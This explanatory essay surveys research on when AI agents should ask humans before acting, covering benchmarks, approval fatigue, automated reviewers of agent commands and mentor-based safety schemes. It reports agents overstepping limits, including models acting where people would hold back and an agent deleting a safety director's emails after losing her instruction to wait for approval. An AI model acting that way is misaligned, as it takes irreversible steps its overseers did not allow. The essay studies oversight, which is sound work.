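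In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), ten models read 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled the same scenarios. The models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would not have, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have acted. Each student agreed with the other two on only 74% to 80% of scenarios, so some of the models' apparent errors may come from scenarios with no settled answer.

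### Before a step that cannot be undone

The models in that study did respond somewhat to irreversibility. Their willingness to act fell by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, when the proposed action changed from a reversible one, such as moving a file to the trash, to an irreversible one, such as deleting it permanently. These figures are rough because some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways.

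But all ten models asked less often when they had to do the task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. On 48 of the scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments. When it was given tools and had to carry out the same scenarios as tasks, it ended by asking only 4.2% of the time. Pochampally can't say why, because the two tests differed in several respects, including whether the model saw the proposed action. Testing only a model's judgments can evidently make it look more cautious than it is.

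Models are much better at following a rule than at judging for themselves when to ask. Three models made the right choice in 97% to 100% of cases when given a written policy on when to ask. Such a policy may be enough for dangers that a designer can list. Mentors are most useful for dangers that the designer can't list, which the agent has to notice unaided.

A reminder at the right moment helps a little. In *SEAM* (2026), agents filled in forms on websites and reached a final review page. Making them choose there between submitting and stopping lowered the rate at which they confirmed harmful actions by 5 to 12 percentage points, and lowered harmless completions by under 3 points. Harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points when the fact that revealed the harm was on the review page. When the agent had read that fact several steps earlier in an email, this reminder had almost no effect.

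Agents can also lose an instruction to ask for approval. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts how an agent deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for approval. She said this happened because the agent summarised its conversation history and left her instruction out of the summary.

Even a timely question may not resolve an agent's uncertainty. Suppose an agent must change a customer's record and two customers have the same name. Asking which street the customer lives on will identify the right record only if the user knows the street. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) concludes that asking helps only when the answer can distinguish between the possible records.

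Training can improve how agents ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model with 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions on tasks it had not seen and passed more of those tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved performance on coding tasks, and training only on coding tasks improved performance on database tasks. This suggests that the model learned something general about recognising a gap. However, the simulated person always had the answer and never got tired of questions.

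An agent that failed to notice even one fatal action in a hundred would be too unreliable, because small risks add up. A convincing test would put agents in new situations, let them act, and count both the fatal actions they took without asking and the harmless ones they asked about. To be 95% confident that an agent misses fewer than one fatal action in a thousand, testers would need to see it face about 3,000 of them and miss none. The benchmarks above are far too small for that, and the error rates measured on them are far higher than one in a thousand.

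### What it costs to watch

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made the earliest careful estimate of the human time involved. They classed certain events in three Atari games as catastrophic, such as the Road Runner dying on the first level. For the first 4.5 hours of an agent's training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action about to cause such an event. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's blocking and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

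An agent with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the scheme in place, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, where the researchers had chosen catastrophes that were easy to recognise. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but did not stop. Another agent was penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them, and it never stopped causing them. In Pong, it continued because it forgot how bad they were and had to cause more to relearn this.

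Saunders and colleagues calculated that other Atari games would take years of human time, because a person has to supply enough examples of catastrophes for the network to recognise nearly all of them. Watching an entire long training run would also take years. At one decision per second, a run of 100 million steps would occupy a person day and night for over three years.

An agent that asks should need much less attention, because the person looks only at the doubtful cases. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how few those might be. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. An agent that asked only about irreversible actions would ask about 8 of every thousand actions.

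The same study covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time required its user's approval for each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may suit ordinary programming, where most mistakes can be fixed, but it doesn't protect against a trap, because the person steps in after the mistake.

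Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. People supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of their interruptions, so Claude had presumably failed to ask some questions it should have. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

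### What an approval is worth

People seem to answer frequent questions carelessly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless, but the difference suggests that users read a plan more closely than a single command.

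Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers, gave them coding work with the agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers let most of the dangerous commands through even early in a session. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users.

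This is a serious problem for an agent that learns from the answers. Suppose the agent thinks a command has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and its user approves every safe command and 86.4% of dangerous ones, as the testers did. By Bayes' rule, an approval lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 8.8%. An approval given after a long session lowers it only to about 9.5%. The agent has used the person's time and learned almost nothing. If it treats the approval as proof of safety, it is worse off than before it asked.

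*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and counts a lack of effective user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

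Developers have responded by having automated reviewers answer most of the questions instead of people. Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to have to choose between frequent approvals and none, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). A separate agent can now review the actions that would have needed a person's permission, and sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often. Anthropic made a similar automatic check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. In the test with the planted commands, Anthropic's check blocked 89% of them.

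An automatic check can recognise a command that would be dangerous almost anywhere. It helps less when the danger depends on a fact that only the user knows, such as which switch controls the freezer. Those cases are worth a person's attention, and people may answer better if agents ask them about little else. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to agents that ask often or seldom, plant the same dangerous requests in both groups, and compare how many each group catches. The experiment would need to run for weeks, on work that the participants care about, because people might also become careless with an agent that is nearly always right.

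### Dangers that no single step reveals

An attentive person can still give a bad answer. Suppose the household robot asks to unplug an extension lead, then silence a beeping alarm, then shut the kitchen door. The resident allows each action without realising that the freezer is plugged into that lead and that the beeping was its warning. Cohen and Hutter objected for this reason to designs in which a supervisor blocks dangerous actions.

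The Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues don't settle this question, because they included only catastrophes that an agent could avoid at the last moment, for example by moving a paddle away from a forbidden area. The person watching therefore needed no skill at the game. The researchers contrast these catastrophes with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier.

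Talking with an agent may also make people less watchful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people reviewed text from a language model, some of which contained errors. People who had first answered clarifying questions from the model noticed 40% of the errors, while the others noticed 50%. They also agreed with the faulty text more often, 66% of the time compared with 57%. Perhaps they assumed that the model had followed their wishes because it had asked about them.

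A reader raised a broader version of the objection with Kosoy. The reader argued that a mentor would need to understand a great deal about an advanced agent's reasoning, including its model of the world, to avoid every catastrophe and sometimes choose the best action. It was unclear who could do that.

One reply is that Kosoy's mentor, like Cohen and Hutter's, acts in the agent's place instead of judging its plan. A resident who wanted to clean the kitchen would not unplug the freezer, silence its alarm and leave, so nobody has to spot the flaw in a proposal to do so. Most of the evidence on approvals is about people judging proposals, so it counts much more against asking for permission than against handing over control.

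The reply is weaker when the mentor takes over partway through. Kosoy conceded that a person who behaves sensibly alone may not do so alongside an agent, because the person doesn't know what the agent was in the middle of doing. Kosoy suggested a diary in which whoever is in control writes down their reasoning, so that the other can carry on. The reader then raised the case of an agent building a nuclear reactor that the mentor doesn't understand. Kosoy replied that a mentor would not build a reactor without first seeing it explained, so an agent that keeps to what the mentor might do would not build one without an explanation either. The reader thought this amounted to requiring the agent to be transparent. Kosoy partly agreed, but argued that transparency would follow from the design without a separate technique. Nobody had turned the idea into a proof at that point.

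### How good a mentor has to be

Another reply to the objection is that the mentor only needs to be good enough to stay out of traps. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) works out what "good enough" means for a person who blocks actions. Suppose the person's estimate of each action's value is off by at most β. The person blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest one.

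If a person's estimates of action values are off by at most β, and they block only actions they rate more than 2β below their top-rated one, they never block the best action. They can underrate it by β and overrate another action by β, which puts it at most 2β behind. An action they allow is truly worth at most 4β less than the best, because the rule allows a gap of 2β and the two estimates can each be off by β. For example, say values run from 0 to 1, the best action is worth 0.9 and a trap is worth 0. A person whose estimates are within 0.2 of the truth will always block the trap, because it falls 0.9 short and the limit is 0.8. With errors of up to 0.25, the limit is 1 and the trap might get through.

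So a mentor with quite a poor idea of what is best can still keep an agent out of a severe trap. However, the value of an action in this calculation includes everything that follows from it. A person who fails to see that unplugging the lead will spoil the food therefore makes a large error in estimating that action's value. The bound also applies to each action separately, so a long series of slightly bad actions can still add up to a large loss.

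A mentor can be useful even when their decisions are bad. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) simulated a doctor who decides whether to give patients a drug. The doctor can see each patient's mood and economic circumstances, which affect the outcome, but the agent cannot. The doctor's decisions were worse than random guessing. An agent that ignored the doctor did no better than chance, even though it knew the drug's exact average effect. An agent that knew what the doctor intended to do, but was free to do something else, did better than both the doctor and the agent that ignored the doctor.

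The doctor's intention gave the agent information about the patient that it could not observe directly. For instance, if a doctor tends to give the drug to patients it harms, an agent that knows this can do the opposite of what the doctor intends. Zhang and Bareinboim also proved that if a person's decisions depend only on things the agent can see, an agent with a full model of the world loses nothing by ignoring those decisions. The household robot can therefore benefit from asking a resident who remembers how the flat was wired, however muddled the resident's advice.

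But their agent needed that full model before it could correct the doctor's reliably wrong advice and make use of it. An agent that is still learning would have to find out how the doctor's errors relate to the results, and it can't collect that data safely if one of the results is fatal. A learner facing such traps therefore needs advice that is right about them.

Researchers could test whether people can give such advice by building tasks in which disaster takes several individually harmless steps. The same people would sometimes approve an agent's proposals and sometimes take control. Half of the handovers should begin in situations the agent has created, and in some of these people should receive a written account of its reasoning. If people who take control cause few disasters even in situations the agent has created, the replies to the objection hold. If they do well only when they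 start from familiar situations, the agent would have to ask before leaving those situations.
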